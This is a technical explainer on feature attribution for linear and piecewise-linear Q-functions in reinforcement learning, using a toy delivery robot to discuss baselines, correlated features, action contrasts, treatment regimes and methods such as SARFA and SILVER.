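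The starting point of −2 is the intercept plus the weighted means, which is the formula for the constant given in *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026). *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced the widely used SHAP method, gives the constant for a linear model as the intercept alone. That works only if the weighted means add up to zero. In the robot's case, it would give a total of 2 + 2 + 6 = 10 instead of the correct 6.

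Real features are seldom independent, but an analyst can get the same formula by ignoring the dependence and filling in the unknown features with values drawn without regard to the known ones. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, call the results interventional Shapley values. A drawback of this method is that it can evaluate the model on combinations of feature values that never occur.

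In an ordinary tree, such a combination stays within the region if both states come from it, because the region limits each feature separately. In a ReLU network, the combination can fall outside the region, because the limit on one feature can depend on another. In the small network from the previous section, both units are on when b is above 3 and d is above 0.5b. The states b = 4, d = 3 and b = 9, d = 5 both meet these conditions, but taking b from the second and d from the first gives b = 9, d = 3, which does not, because d would have to be above 4.5.

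### Choosing the baseline

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list four common reference points, or baselines: zero, the mean, a sample from the training data, and a structured baseline such as a blurred copy of an image. They argue that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and that studies should report the baseline they used. Methods for neural networks also involve other choices, such as the path in Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity along a path from the baseline to the input. In a linear formula the sensitivity is the same everywhere, so the path makes no difference and the baseline is the main remaining choice.

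*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that tabular data rarely has a neutral baseline, and that switching between zero, the mean and the median can change the attributions fundamentally. Using the mean avoids an arbitrary zero, but the mean may describe a state that cannot occur, such as a person who is half male and half female. A feature at its average value also gets no credit under this baseline, however large its weight.

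It is better to start from the comparison one wants to make. Chen and Covert's team give the example of a doctor who might want to compare an older man's predicted risk of death with that of other older men. The robot's operator, deciding how long to charge, might use a battery level of 3, the top of the region, for comparison. The battery's contribution in state B is then 4 × (2 − 3) = −4, the value lost by having one less unit of charge.

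In reinforcement learning, a mean also depends on the policy that produced the states. A robot that recharges early rarely runs its battery down to 0.5, so the mean battery level across its low-battery states is higher than for a robot that recharges late. The same formula therefore gives the battery a different contribution in the same state, depending on which robot's mean is the baseline. Anyone who reports a mean baseline should say which policy produced the states.

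### Features that move together

So far the weights themselves have not been in doubt. But if two features nearly always rise and fall together, the data may not determine their weights. Suppose the robot has a second battery sensor, based on voltage, whose reading v is almost always equal to b. Here are three formulas for delivering, with the contributions in state B measured from zero:

| Formula | Contribution of b | Contribution of v |
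|---|---|---|
| 2 + 4b − 2d | +8 | 0 |
| 2 + 2b + 2v − 2d | +4 | +4 |
| 2 + 10b − 6v − 2d | +20 | −12 |

All three formulas give the same Q-value whenever the sensors agree. We can learn from the data that the two battery weights add up to 4, but almost nothing about how the 4 is split between them. When the sensors disagree by 0.1, the first and third formulas differ by only 0.6, which errors in the fitted Q-values could easily hide.

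The fitting procedure therefore determines the split. LMUT's updates add the same amount to the weights of two identical features, so any initial difference between the weights remains. If the weights start equal, they end at 2 each, and each sensor looks half as important as a single sensor would. Ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the weights, also favours an even split. Lasso, which penalises their absolute values, tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the others.

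The three formulas behave differently when the sensors disagree. If the voltage sensor fails in state B and reads 0, the first formula still gives 6. The third gives 2 + 20 − 0 − 4 = 18, which is above the 10 for charging, so the robot sets out on a nearly empty battery. The weights correctly describe how each formula responds to its inputs, but not how much the robot's charge is worth.

Interventional Shapley values depend on each sensor's own weight. With a mean of 1.5 for both sensors, the third formula gives +5 for b and −3 for v. Observational Shapley values account for the correlation. Someone who knows b also knows v, so whichever sensor comes first gets all the credit. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets +1 under all three formulas. The drawback is that v gets credit even in the first formula, which does not use it.

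Chen and Janizek's team tested both interventional and observational values and found that the better choice depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict loan defaults and set each applicant's features to their means, starting with the most important. The predicted risk fell much faster when they ranked the features by interventional values. They also simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a lasso model. The observational values recovered more of the 40 genes because they also gave credit to correlated genes that the lasso had left out. By the same reasoning, someone who wants to know how a Q-function uses its inputs should use interventional values, while someone studying which conditions go with high reward may prefer observational ones.

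In *Extracting tactics learned from self-play in general games*, Soemers, Samothrakis and colleagues (2022) encountered correlated features in agents for 43 board games. Their linear formulas score moves by the local patterns they match rather than by estimated future reward, but correlated features make the weights hard to interpret in both cases. The researchers call reading importance from trained weights "error-prone" when features depend on one another. They trace this dependence to several sources, including patterns that contain others by definition and patterns that coincide because of a game's rules. In chess, a pawn's diagonal move is a capture, so the patterns for a diagonal pawn move and a diagonal move onto an enemy piece match the same moves (en passant aside). The two patterns can match different moves in Breakthrough, where pawns can also move diagonally onto empty squares.

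The agent's own play can also make features correlated. The search-based players in the study almost always open noughts and crosses in the centre, so the training data contain few replies to any other opening. Similarly, if a robot accepted distant customers only when its battery was full, battery level and distance would rise together in its data, and their effects would be hard to separate in a model fitted to those data. Soemers and colleagues used decision trees to select a smaller set of features.

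### Weights that cancel noise

A feature can have a large weight even when it has nothing to do with the value. Suppose the robot's battery gauge reads too high in warm weather. It shows m = b + t, where b is the true charge and t is an error that the robot can work out from a thermometer. Since b = m − t, an accurate formula for the value of delivering is 2 + 4m − 4t − 2d. The error has as large a weight as the gauge reading, although delivering is worth no less on a warm day. If t is 3 in state B, the gauge reads 5 and the value is 2 + 20 − 12 − 4 = 6, where the −12 only removes the excess that the error added to the gauge's 20.

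Statisticians call a feature like t a suppressor. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues describe the problem for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013). One channel picks up a brain signal mixed with a disturbance such as the heartbeat, and another picks up only the disturbance. The best linear model subtracts the second from the first, giving them weights of 1 and −1.

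In another of their examples, the model distinguishes between two mental states. The second channel has the same average in both states, yet the best model gives it twice the weight of the first. Including the second channel raises the correlation between the model's output and the true state from 0.83 to 0.92. The researchers warn that a surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

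*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) shows that a linear model can give an arbitrarily high weight to a feature unrelated to the target. Shapley values and several other popular methods also assign importance to such features, called suppressors. If the features were independent, the same weights would mean something quite different, because each feature would add information of its own. A reader cannot tell from the formula alone which is the case. For example, a hiring model with a weight on sex may be favouring one sex, or it may be removing the influence of sex from its other inputs. Haufe and colleagues conclude that interpreting even simple models requires knowledge of how the data arose.

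Haufe and Meinecke's team propose replacing each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) confirms that a suppressor then gets no importance in a simple two-feature problem. In the robot example, temperature also gets no importance if it is unrelated to charge and distance, because the Q-value does not vary with t and the covariance is therefore zero. Brain researchers use the method, for example in *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*.

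However, the covariance also assigns importance to the voltage sensor in the formula that does not use it. Like the observational Shapley values, it describes which features are associated with high Q-values in the data. The weights are still needed to show how the formula's output would change if one input changed.

### Coefficients as importance in two recent methods

Two methods from 2025 use the coefficients of a value model directly as measures of importance. With VRAIL, Kim and colleagues found that having the passenger on board is a subgoal in the taxi task. That feature's weight, averaged over ten training runs, is the largest of 19.

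The 19 features appear to be yes-or-no indicators for five rows, five columns, five passenger locations (including the taxi) and four destinations. Exactly one indicator in each group is on, so adding 1 to all five passenger weights and subtracting 1 from all four destination weights leaves every value unchanged but makes the passenger look more important. Such shifts don't change the differences between weights within a group, so the weights support the claim that the value is higher with the passenger in the taxi than waiting at a stand, but they don't show that the passenger matters more than the taxi's row or column.

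Agents that used the linear model to shape their rewards learned the task in all ten runs, compared with eight out of ten for a standard deep Q-network, although they took slightly longer to reach the highest reward threshold. These results are evidence that the fitted values are useful for shaping rewards, but they do not test the ranking of the features.

Yi and colleagues address the instability of the weights themselves. Their spectral method dampens combinations of features that barely vary in the data, and one version, spectral cut-off, removes them completely. With the robot's two battery sensors, b + v varies a lot and b − v hardly varies. The cut-off would remove the weight on the difference and leave each sensor with a weight of 2. This result is repeatable, but the even split comes from the method, not the data.

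They tested the method on simulated video recommendations with known weights. One simulation had 72 features, with half of the true weights positive and half negative. Two of the method's three versions recovered these weights much more accurately than ordinary least squares or lasso. In a second simulation, meant to test interpretability, the new method's estimates stayed close to the true weights, while a kernel model explained with SHAP produced 18 extreme values, a neural network explained with SHAP produced 12, and lasso produced 11. But all the true weights in this simulation were equal, so it could not test whether the method ranks features correctly. Also, SHAP values are contributions, so they may not belong on the same scale as weights.

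On the Kuaishou data, the features with the largest shares of the coefficients were the user's activity level (11.42%), the type of music (10.37%) and the type of upload (9.32%). Yi and colleagues checked the ranking by keeping only the top features. The reward was 0.599 with all 34 features and 0.649 with the top five. The paper gives both 0.599 and 0.649 for the top four. On advertising data from Taobao, the reward rose from 0.02 with all 14 features to 0.045 with the top three, then fell to 0.025 with the top two.

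These results suggest that the top-ranked features carry much of the useful information. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had also tested equally small random sets of features, since a linear model may improve just from having fewer weights to estimate.

The user's activity level has the largest share of any feature in the Kuaishou list, but it cannot affect which video the greedy policy recommends. The formula adds a weighted sum of the user's features to a weighted sum of the video's features, so activity level adds the same amount to the value of every video.

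## From the value of an action to the choice between actions

A greedy choice depends only on the differences between Q-values, so a feature can add a lot to every Q-value without affecting the choice, as the user's activity level does in the Kuaishou model. To explain a choice, we have to work out what each feature contributes to those differences.

### Terms that all actions share

Suppose we add some function of the state, f(s), to the Q-value of every action:

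Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + f(s)

When we compare two actions, f(s) cancels:

Q′(s, a) − Q′(s, a′) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)

The actions keep their order, so the greedy agent makes the same choice in every state, however large f(s) is.

Suppose the robot also records the number of parcels waiting at the depot, and each parcel adds 10 to the value of both actions, because the robot will eventually deliver it either way. With 12 parcels waiting, delivering in state A is worth 140 and charging is worth 135. The parcels account for 120 of each value but do not affect the decision.

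Shared terms are common because some states are better than others whatever the agent does next. In Mountain Car, most of the average value of −29.4 for pushing right on the left slope is the penalty for a climb the car must make whichever way it pushes.

### Subtracting one formula from another

The contrast between two actions is the Q-value of one minus the Q-value of the other. If both are linear, we can subtract them term by term:

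Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′) = (w_a · x + b_a) − (w_a′ · x + b_a′) = (w_a − w_a′) · x + (b_a − b_a′)

A feature's contribution to the contrast is the difference between its two weights, times its value. A positive contribution favours a and a negative one favours a′. Here are the robot's two states, with contributions measured from zero:

| | Battery | Distance | Intercept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A: deliver | +4 | −4 | 20 | 20 |
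| State A: charge | +4 | −3 | 14 | 15 |
| **State A: deliver minus charge** | **0** | **−1** | **+6** | **5** |
| State B: charge | +1 | −3 | 12 | 10 |
| State B: deliver | +8 | −4 | 2 | 6 |
| **State B: charge minus deliver** | **−7** | **+1** | **+10** | **4** |

In state A, the battery adds 4 to both action values, so it contributes nothing to the contrast. In state B, it contributes −7, which counts heavily against charging even though the battery is low. This is because the contribution is measured from an empty battery, which would give the robot even more reason to charge than its current charge of 2. Measured from the region's mean charge of 1.5 and mean distance of 5 km, the battery contributes −1.75, distance −1.5 and the constant 7.25.

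The intercepts determine both choices. Without them, the contrast would be −1 in state A and −6 in state B, and the robot would choose the other action in both states. An intercept belongs to no feature, but these intercepts change at the battery split, so their effect should be attributed partly to the battery.

The split determines nearly every choice this robot makes. When the battery is above 3, delivering beats charging by 6 − 0.5d, which is at least 1 for any customer within 10 km. When the battery is at most 3, charging beats delivering by 10 − 3.5b + 0.5d, which is negative only if the battery is above about 2.86 and the customer is less than 1 km away. Outside this small region, the weights in the contrast affect the size of the gap between the two actions' values, but not which action is better.

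In an LMUT, the two formulas come from separate trees. If the state falls in region r of one and region r′ of the other, the contrast is

(w_a,r − w_a′,r′) · x + (b_a,r − b_a′,r′)

This formula holds only where the two regions overlap. Suppose the tree for delivering splits on the battery at 3, while the tree for charging splits on distance at 5 km. This creates four overlaps, each with its own contrast. Two trees with 100 leaves each can have up to 10,000 overlaps, so the contrast may be much harder to read than either tree.

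Fitting errors also matter more in a contrast. Suppose the battery's true weight is 0.5 for both actions, but the trees' estimates are 0.6 and 0.45. At a charge of 8, these errors change the two values by 0.8 and −0.4, which are small changes to values of 20 and 15. But in the contrast, the battery contributes 1.2 when it should contribute nothing.

### Choosing the rival

With more than two actions, we also have to decide what to compare the chosen action with. Suppose the robot can also wait where it is, which is worth 15 − d when the battery is above 3. In state A, waiting is worth 13, so the robot still delivers.

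| Deliver compared with | Battery | Distance | Intercept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charging, the runner-up | 0 | −1 | +6 | 5 |
| Waiting | +4 | −2 | +5 | 7 |
| The average of the two | +2 | −1.5 | +5.5 | 6 |

The battery feature contributes nothing to the robot's choice to deliver instead of charging, but it contributes more than any other feature to the choice to deliver instead of waiting. Both answers are correct, and if someone has asked about a particular alternative, that is the right action to compare against.

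When nobody has named an action to compare against, the runner-up is a natural default because its value is closest to that of the chosen action. But a different action may overtake the chosen one first as the state changes. If the customer in state A moves further away, waiting becomes better than delivering once the distance reaches 9 km, while charging, the runner-up, does not until 12 km.

The average includes every alternative, even absurd ones. If the robot could also drive into a river, an action with a value of −985, the average value of the alternatives would be −319, and the contrast would mostly explain why the robot didn't drive into the river.

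A full explanation compares the chosen action with each alternative in turn, since a greedy action must have a higher Q-value than all of them. This can make the explanation long. In the Atari game RoadRunner, which has 18 actions, every choice would need 17 comparisons.

### Treatment decisions

Medical statisticians build the contrast into the Q-function itself. They study dynamic treatment regimes, which are rules for choosing a patient's next treatment from the patient's history so far. One way to estimate such rules is a version of Q-learning that fits a regression for each decision, starting with the last. For two treatments coded as a = 0 and a = 1, the linear form is

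Q(h, a) = β · h + a(ψ · h)

The list h holds the patient's history, with a 1 at the start so that β and ψ can each include an intercept. The value is β · h with treatment 0 and β · h + ψ · h with treatment 1. The contrast is ψ · h, and the rule is to give treatment 1 whenever ψ · h is positive, so the choice depends only on ψ. In the robot's low-battery region, with charging as a = 1, β · h is 2 + 4b − 2d and ψ · h is 10 − 3.5b + 0.5d.

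*A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Wang and Tom, 2026) uses simulated data on 500 patients, with one measurement before each of two decisions. The estimated contrast for the second decision is 479.88 − 1.54L₂, where L₂ is the second measurement, so the rule is to treat patients whose L₂ is below 312. One patient has an L₂ of about 358 and a predicted outcome of about 908 without treatment. Treatment would lower this patient's predicted outcome by about 71. The first measurement contributes about 552 of the 908, but it does not affect the size of that drop because it does not appear in the contrast.

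A feature can also matter for one decision but not the next. In the model from *Optimising dynamic treatment regimens using sequential multiple assignment randomised trials data*, the patient's first observation has a weight in ψ for the first treatment, but only in β for the second.

*Who will benefit from antidepressants in the acute treatment of bipolar depression?* applies the method to the choice between high doses of bupropion and paroxetine for real patients. One symptom score, SUMD1, helps predict the outcome but has no weight in the treatment part of the model, so it cannot affect the recommendation. The resulting rule recommends bupropion for patients with sedation side effects and low mood severity, and paroxetine for everyone else. The paper reports a significant interaction between treatment and mood severity at the 90% level, but does not list the interaction with sedation as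 significant, even though sedation is part of the rule.

Only the contrast matters for the decision, so advantage learning (A-learning) models the contrast and can leave the rest of the Q-function unspecified. It also needs a model of how likely each patient was to receive each treatment. On Wang and Tom's simulated data, A-learning put the threshold for the second treatment at 353 instead of 312, so a patient with an L₂ of 331 would get the treatment under one method but not the other. A-learning's rules were the closest to the true ones.

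The two methods can disagree because a regression that fits the whole Q-function can offset errors in the part shared between actions by distorting the differences between them. LMUT has a similar risk because it fits whole Q-values, and much of their variation may be shared between actions.

Another form of A-learning, which Wang and Tom attribute to Murphy, models the regret of each treatment. Regret is the expected loss from choosing that treatment instead of the best one, so it is always a contrast with the best action.

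### Uncertainty in the contrast

The weights in ψ are estimates, and a recommendation based on them should come with some measure of their uncertainty. For the last decision, ordinary regression methods can supply confidence intervals. Earlier decisions are harder, because the outcome that the regression has to predict is itself an estimate. It assumes that the patient will get the better treatment later:

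β · h + max(0, ψ · h)

The maximum has a kink at zero, so errors in ψ do not cancel. Suppose the later treatment makes no difference to a group of patients, so their true contrast is 0, and the estimate is equally likely to be +10 or −10. The average estimate is correct, but the maximum is 10 half the time and 0 the other half, so it averages 5 instead of 0. When many patients have contrasts close to zero, the estimates for earlier decisions do not follow the bell curve that standard confidence intervals are based on.

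*Modified interactive Q-learning for attenuating the impact of model misspecification* handles the kink by assuming that no patient has a contrast of exactly zero, but warns that the estimates for the first decision can still be biased. The Q-learning update in reinforcement learning also takes a maximum over estimated values, so near ties between actions can inflate their Q-values in the same way.

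### Explaining a prediction, a margin or a choice

Even the Q-value of the chosen action can be misleading. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) describes a grid with two rows of two squares below the goal. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal adds 10. Going north is the best action in every square, but its value is 8 in the lower row and 9 in the upper row.

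An observer who knew neither coordinate would predict the average, 8.5. Learning that the agent is in the lower row reduces the prediction by 0.5, whether or not the observer knows the column. The row's Shapley value is therefore −0.5 and the column's is 0. But the agent goes north everywhere, so neither coordinate affects which action it takes.

Beechey and colleagues argue that the problem arises because a value function predicts the return of an agent that sees every feature and follows its usual policy. The agent still sees a feature that is hidden from the predictor, so the credit given to that feature explains only the prediction.

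The contrast solves part of this problem. A step sideways lowers the return by 1 and leaves the agent in the same row, so north is worth 1 more than east in every square, and the row gets no credit. But the row matters again when we compare north with south. South is worth 7 from the upper row, because the agent has to come back, and also 7 from the lower row, assuming that an agent that walks into a wall stays where it is. North is therefore worth 2 more than south in the upper row and 1 more in the lower row.

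A feature affects the choice only if changing it could make the margin negative. In state A, distance contributes −1 to the contrast with charging, so it affects the margin, but no distance up to 10 km would make the robot charge.

The contrast between two actions cannot explain how an agent chooses when their values are tied. In another of Beechey and colleagues' examples, an agent turns left at a junction if it sees a road sign and right otherwise. Both routes are equally short, so the contrast between left and right is always zero, even though the sign determines which way the agent turns. The choice depends on how the agent breaks ties, which its Q-function does not record.

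### Removing one feature at a time

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma et al., 2019) introduces SARFA, a method meant to isolate the features behind a choice without needing a linear formula. SARFA changes one feature of the state at a time, for example by removing a piece from a chessboard, and compares the agent's Q-values before and after to give that feature a score, called its saliency.

Specificity is one of two properties the scores were designed to have. It means that a feature scores highly only if removing it hurts the chosen action more than the others. In one chess example, White plays a bishop move that traps Black's rook and queen. White's own queen has nothing to do with the trap, but removing it makes every move much worse. Earlier methods, which used the change in the Q-value, the state's value or the whole policy, therefore highlighted White's queen.

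To measure specificity, SARFA turns the Q-values into shares that add up to 1, using the softmax function. The share of the chosen action â is

P(s, â) = exp(Q(s, â)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a))

If s′ is the state after the change, the loss of share is

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

Adding the same amount to every Q-value has no effect on the shares, so common terms cancel here too.

Relevance, the second property, means that a feature scores low if removing it mainly changes the values of the other actions. SARFA calculates shares among the other actions alone, before and after the change, and measures how far they move with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is zero when the shares stay the same. It converts D into a similarity K between 0 and 1, and combines K with the loss of share:

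K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

The score S is the harmonic mean of K and Δp, which is low if either of them is low.

We can apply the method to the robot in state A by replacing one reading at a time. The robot has only one other action, so K is always 1.

| Change to state A | Deliver minus charge | Share of deliver | Δp | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0.993 | – | – |
| Battery from 8 to 5 | 5 | 0.993 | 0 | 0 |
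| Distance from 2 to 10 km | 1 | 0.731 | 0.262 | 0.42 |
| Battery from 8 to 2 | −4 | 0.018 | 0.975 | 0.99 |

The battery's score is either 0 or 0.99, depending on whether the new reading crosses the split. The contrast formula describes only the region above 3, so it gives the battery no weight in state A.

The scores also depend on the scale of the rewards. If every reward were ten times larger, the robot would make the same choices, but moving the customer to 10 km would reduce the margin from 50 to 10. The share of delivering would stay very close to 1, so distance would score about 0.0001 instead of 0.42.

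A deeper objection to relevance involves a black pawn in the same chess position. Removing the pawn would raise the value of a different bishop move without affecting the value of the move White played, so SARFA gives the pawn a low score. But someone who asks why White did not play the other bishop move needs to know about the pawn, because it makes that move worse. SARFA identifies features that support the chosen action, while a contrast also includes features that count against an alternative action.

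Puri and colleagues tested whether the scores help people solve chess puzzles. Forty players with Elo ratings between 1600 and 2000, a strong club level, saw fifteen puzzles. Each puzzle had either no highlighting or the important pieces highlighted by one of three methods. The moves came from Stockfish, a chess engine.

| Highlighting | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
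| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
| Greydanus and colleagues' method | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
| Iyer and colleagues' method | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

Compared with having no map, players did better with SARFA's maps and worse with the maps from the two earlier methods. The researchers observed that the Greydanus maps often confused players by highlighting pieces unrelated to the solution. They describe the Iyer maps as marginally better than no map, which contradicts their own figures.

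The study is good evidence that a badly chosen explanation can do harm, but weaker evidence that the players understood the engine, because every puzzle has a correct move and a map can help simply by hinting at it. A separate test on 100 puzzles also relied on human judgement of the position. Three expert players marked the pieces they considered important, and SARFA's scores matched their choices better than the earlier methods' scores did.

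### Fitting a formula to the choice itself

Another approach is to skip Q-values and fit a linear formula to the agent's actions. Li, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *From Explainability to Interpretability*, do this with a method called SILVER:

1. It records the states that a trained agent visits and calculates each feature's Shapley value for the agent's action.
2. It groups states with similar Shapley values, using as many groups as there are actions.
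3. It finds recorded states that lie about halfway between two groups, where the agent should be close to indifferent.
4. It fits a linear formula to those states, which becomes the boundary between the two actions.

For a deep Q-network that plays Cart Pole, the formula is

f = −0.5x − 0.687v − 1.09θ − ω − 0.018

where x and v are the cart's position and velocity, and θ and ω are the pole's angle and rotation speed. The rule is to push left if f is positive and right otherwise. If the pole leans or rotates to the right, f falls and the cart moves right to catch it. Over ten games, this rule and similar ones for agents trained with two other algorithms, PPO and A2C, all achieved the maximum score of 500.

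The sign of f indicates which of the two actions is preferred, as it does for a contrast, but f is not measured in units of reward. Doubling all its weights would leave every choice the same, so only the ratios between the weights carry information about the policy.

Even these ratios can vary a lot. For an agent trained with PPO, Li and colleagues give the pole's angle and rotation speed equal weights. *ReShap*, which fits its formula to all the states the agent visits, weights the angle about 6.5 times as heavily as the rotation speed. It reports similar performance for the two methods. The agents were not identical, but the gap suggests that quite different formulas can balance the pole.

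The Mountain Car results are harder to interpret. The deep Q-network's rule pushes left when 0.013x − v + 0.0033 is positive, which roughly means pushing in the direction the car is already moving, a sensible way to build up speed. The PPO rule applies the same test to 0.35x − v − 0.3. In the standard version of the task, x is at most 0.6 and the speed is at most 0.07, so this formula is always negative and the car would always push right. The A2C rule has the same problem. Always pushing right does not get the car up the hill, yet Li and colleagues report that both rules outperformed the original agents. The printed formulas may use rescaled features or contain errors.

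### Treating an action's number as a quantity

SILVER's calculations treat action labels as numbers. This is harmless with two actions. If left is 0 and right is 1, the average label is the probability of going right. With three or more actions, the average may have no sensible meaning. If the robot's actions are 0 for deliver, 1 for charge and 2 for wait, an even mix of delivering and waiting averages 1, the label for charging. Beechey and colleagues had already ruled out this kind of calculation because it is "not meaningful to sum discrete actions".

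Two later papers nevertheless test it on games with up to 18 actions, alongside other models. Both fit one linear formula to the number of the agent's action and round the result to a whole number. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* rounds down, while *ReShap* rounds to the nearest action. In a worked example from MsPacman, *ReShap* obtains 6.76, which means action 7 under its method but would mean action 6 if rounded down.

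The formula assumes that the actions lie in a meaningful order with equal steps between them. In LunarLander, action 0 does nothing, 1 fires the left engine, 2 the main engine and 3 the right engine. Numbering the same actions differently would produce a different formula, and possibly a different policy.

An example in *ReShap* shows how the averaging can fail. For one state, a logistic regression gives probabilities of 0.03 to action 0, 0.38 to the left engine (action 1), 0.28 to the main engine (action 2) and 0.31 to the right engine (action 3), so it fires the left engine. The average action number is 0.38 × 1 + 0.28 × 2 + 0.31 × 3 = 1.87, which rounds to 2, the main engine, even though that is the least likely of the three engines.

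The weights are equally hard to interpret. In another LunarLander state, the linear formula gives 2.02, which rounds to 2, the action that fires the main engine. The paper takes the +0.46 contribution of vertical velocity as confirmation that the speed of descent drives this choice. However, removing only the velocity term gives 1.56, which still rounds to 2, as does the intercept alone, 1.81.

*ReShap* itself calls this use of regression "ill-posed", and its results support that judgement. The table shows how much of the original agent's return each kind of model earned:

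| Task and training algorithm | Linear formula for action number | Logistic regression | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| MsPacman, PPO | 64.3% | 74.1% | about 100% |
| MsPacman, deep Q-network | 41.9% | 87.1% | about 100% |
| RoadRunner, PPO | about 0% | 107.0% | 102.7% |
| RoadRunner, deep Q-network | about 0% | 90.5% | 98.9% |
| LunarLander, PPO | −258.1% | 99.1% | 81.8% |
| LunarLander, A2C | −598.8% | 44.9% | 55.0% |
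| LunarLander, deep Q-network | −1471.0% | 198.4% | 45.6% |

Logistic regression is also linear, but it has a separate formula for each action and does not depend on how the actions are numbered. The difference between two of its formulas is a contrast between those actions, measured in log-odds instead of reward. Adding the same expression to every formula leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a large weight on vertical velocity in one action's formula means little until we compare it with the weights on vertical velocity in the others.

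Both papers also report a study of whether people could use their explanations, with 30 participants in the first and 50 in the second. Participants saw states from MsPacman together with a decision tree, worked out which action the tree would choose in four cases, and rated how much they trusted it. They did not have to read a linear formula. The tree's inputs were unnamed numbers produced by a neural network, so a participant could follow every branch correctly without learning what in the game had led to the action.

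The second study may not have used the tree from its own paper. *ReShap*'s example tree for MsPacman tests features 13, 7 and 11, with thresholds between about 0.8 and 20. The study's questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, most of them in the thousands, which match the features and scale of the tree in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*.

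## Crediting the features that decide which region applies

In state A, the battery affects the choice between delivering and charging even though its weight in the contrast between them is zero, because the battery level determines which formulas apply. If the charge falls from 8 to 2 while the customer stays 2 km away, deliver minus charge drops from +5 to −4, and the robot charges instead of delivering.

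### What changes at a split

The robot's contrast, deliver minus charge, has one formula on each side of the split:

- Battery above 3: 6 − 0.5d
- Battery at most 3: −10 + 3.5b − 0.5d

Crossing the split lowers the intercept by 16 and raises the battery's weight from 0 to 3.5, which adds 7 at a charge of 2. Together these changes account for the whole drop of 9. Multiplying weights by inputs leaves out this drop because it uses only one region's formula, and the drop is the difference between the two.

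As the battery's charge falls from 8, the contrast stays at 5 until the charge reaches 3, where the contrast jumps down to −0.5. The contrast then falls by another 3.5 as the charge drops to 2.

### Why one score per feature is not enough

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove that no list with one score per feature can in general have both of two attractive properties:

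- **Completeness.** Anyone who knows the scores and the state can work out the model's output. A second version requires only the difference between the output and the output at a baseline.
- **Weak dependence.** Within a region, the scores stay the same from state to state and depend only on that region's weights and intercept.

The proof is a counting argument. With D features, a linear formula has D weights and an intercept, but the list has only D scores. Two different formulas must therefore share the same scores, so their outputs can't both be recovered from that list. For example, the robot's weights for delivering on a high battery would still be 0.5 and −2 if the intercept were 10 instead of 20.

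The count rules out only scores that vary continuously with the formula. Interleaving digits could pack three numbers into two, but the result would be useless as a measure of importance. The weights are still enough for differences from a baseline if the model has no intercepts, or if the state and the baseline lie in the same region.

Integrated Gradients, which adds up sensitivities along a straight path from the baseline, is complete but lacks weak dependence. Srinivas and Fleuret demonstrate this with a function of two inputs. It equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1, 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1, and 0 otherwise. With a baseline of (0, 0), the method gives these scores:

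| Input | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 | 6 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 | 16 |

All three inputs fall under the formula 3x₁ + x₂, yet x₂ gets the larger score at the first and x₁ at the last. The scores differ because the paths to these inputs cross the two regions in different proportions. The path to (4, 4) is in the lower region from (0, 0) to (1, 1), which adds 1 to the score for x₁ and 3 to the score for x₂. The rest of the path is in the upper region and adds 9 and 3. Most of the path to (1.5, 1.5) is in the lower region, where x₂ has the larger weight.

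Srinivas and Fleuret call the scores for the first two inputs counter-intuitive, because a small change in x₁ has three times the effect of the same change in x₂. That objection applies if the question is what a small change would do, but an explanation of how the output rose from 0 to 6 has to include the stretch through the lower region.

### Reporting the intercepts separately

As a remedy, Srinivas and Fleuret propose a full-gradient representation, which lists the sensitivity to each feature and adds a separate term for every intercept inside the network. Within a region these quantities are constant, and together with the state they give the exact output.

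The small ReLU network from earlier has two intercepts, the −3 in its first unit, max(0, b − 3), and the 10 at its output:

| | Battery | Distance | First unit's intercept | Output intercept | Q(deliver) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | +16 | 0 | −6 | 10 | 20 |
| State B | +4 | −8 | 0 | 10 | 6 |

The −6 disappears in state B because the first unit is off. This shows that a different formula applies, but not that the low battery switched the unit off. Finding that cause requires looking at the unit's inputs.

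With images, part of this difficulty goes away, because the intercept terms of a convolutional network have positions in the picture. Srinivas and Fleuret add these terms to the pixel contributions to make a single map, FullGrad. On ImageNet photographs, blacking out the lowest-ranked pixels changed the network's output less with FullGrad's rankings than with those of four other methods. They acknowledge that their proof again applies to this map, because it gives one score per pixel. The robot's battery reading and distance have no spatial layout, so its intercept terms would stay unassigned.

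### Listing the tests

The simplest way to describe a region of a tree is to list the tests that lead to it. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2022) write each leaf as a rule of this kind in *Linear TreeShap*. In their weather example, one rule predicts a 40% chance of rain when the temperature is above 19, there is no cloud and the wind speed is at most 8. For the robot in state A, the only test is "battery above 3".

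A list of tests describes only the current state, so it needs no assumptions about states the agent never meets. But it doesn't show how much each feature matters, and some of the tests may be irrelevant to the choice of action because the other branch leads to the same one. In Gjærum and colleagues' docking tree, a list can contain 15 tests.

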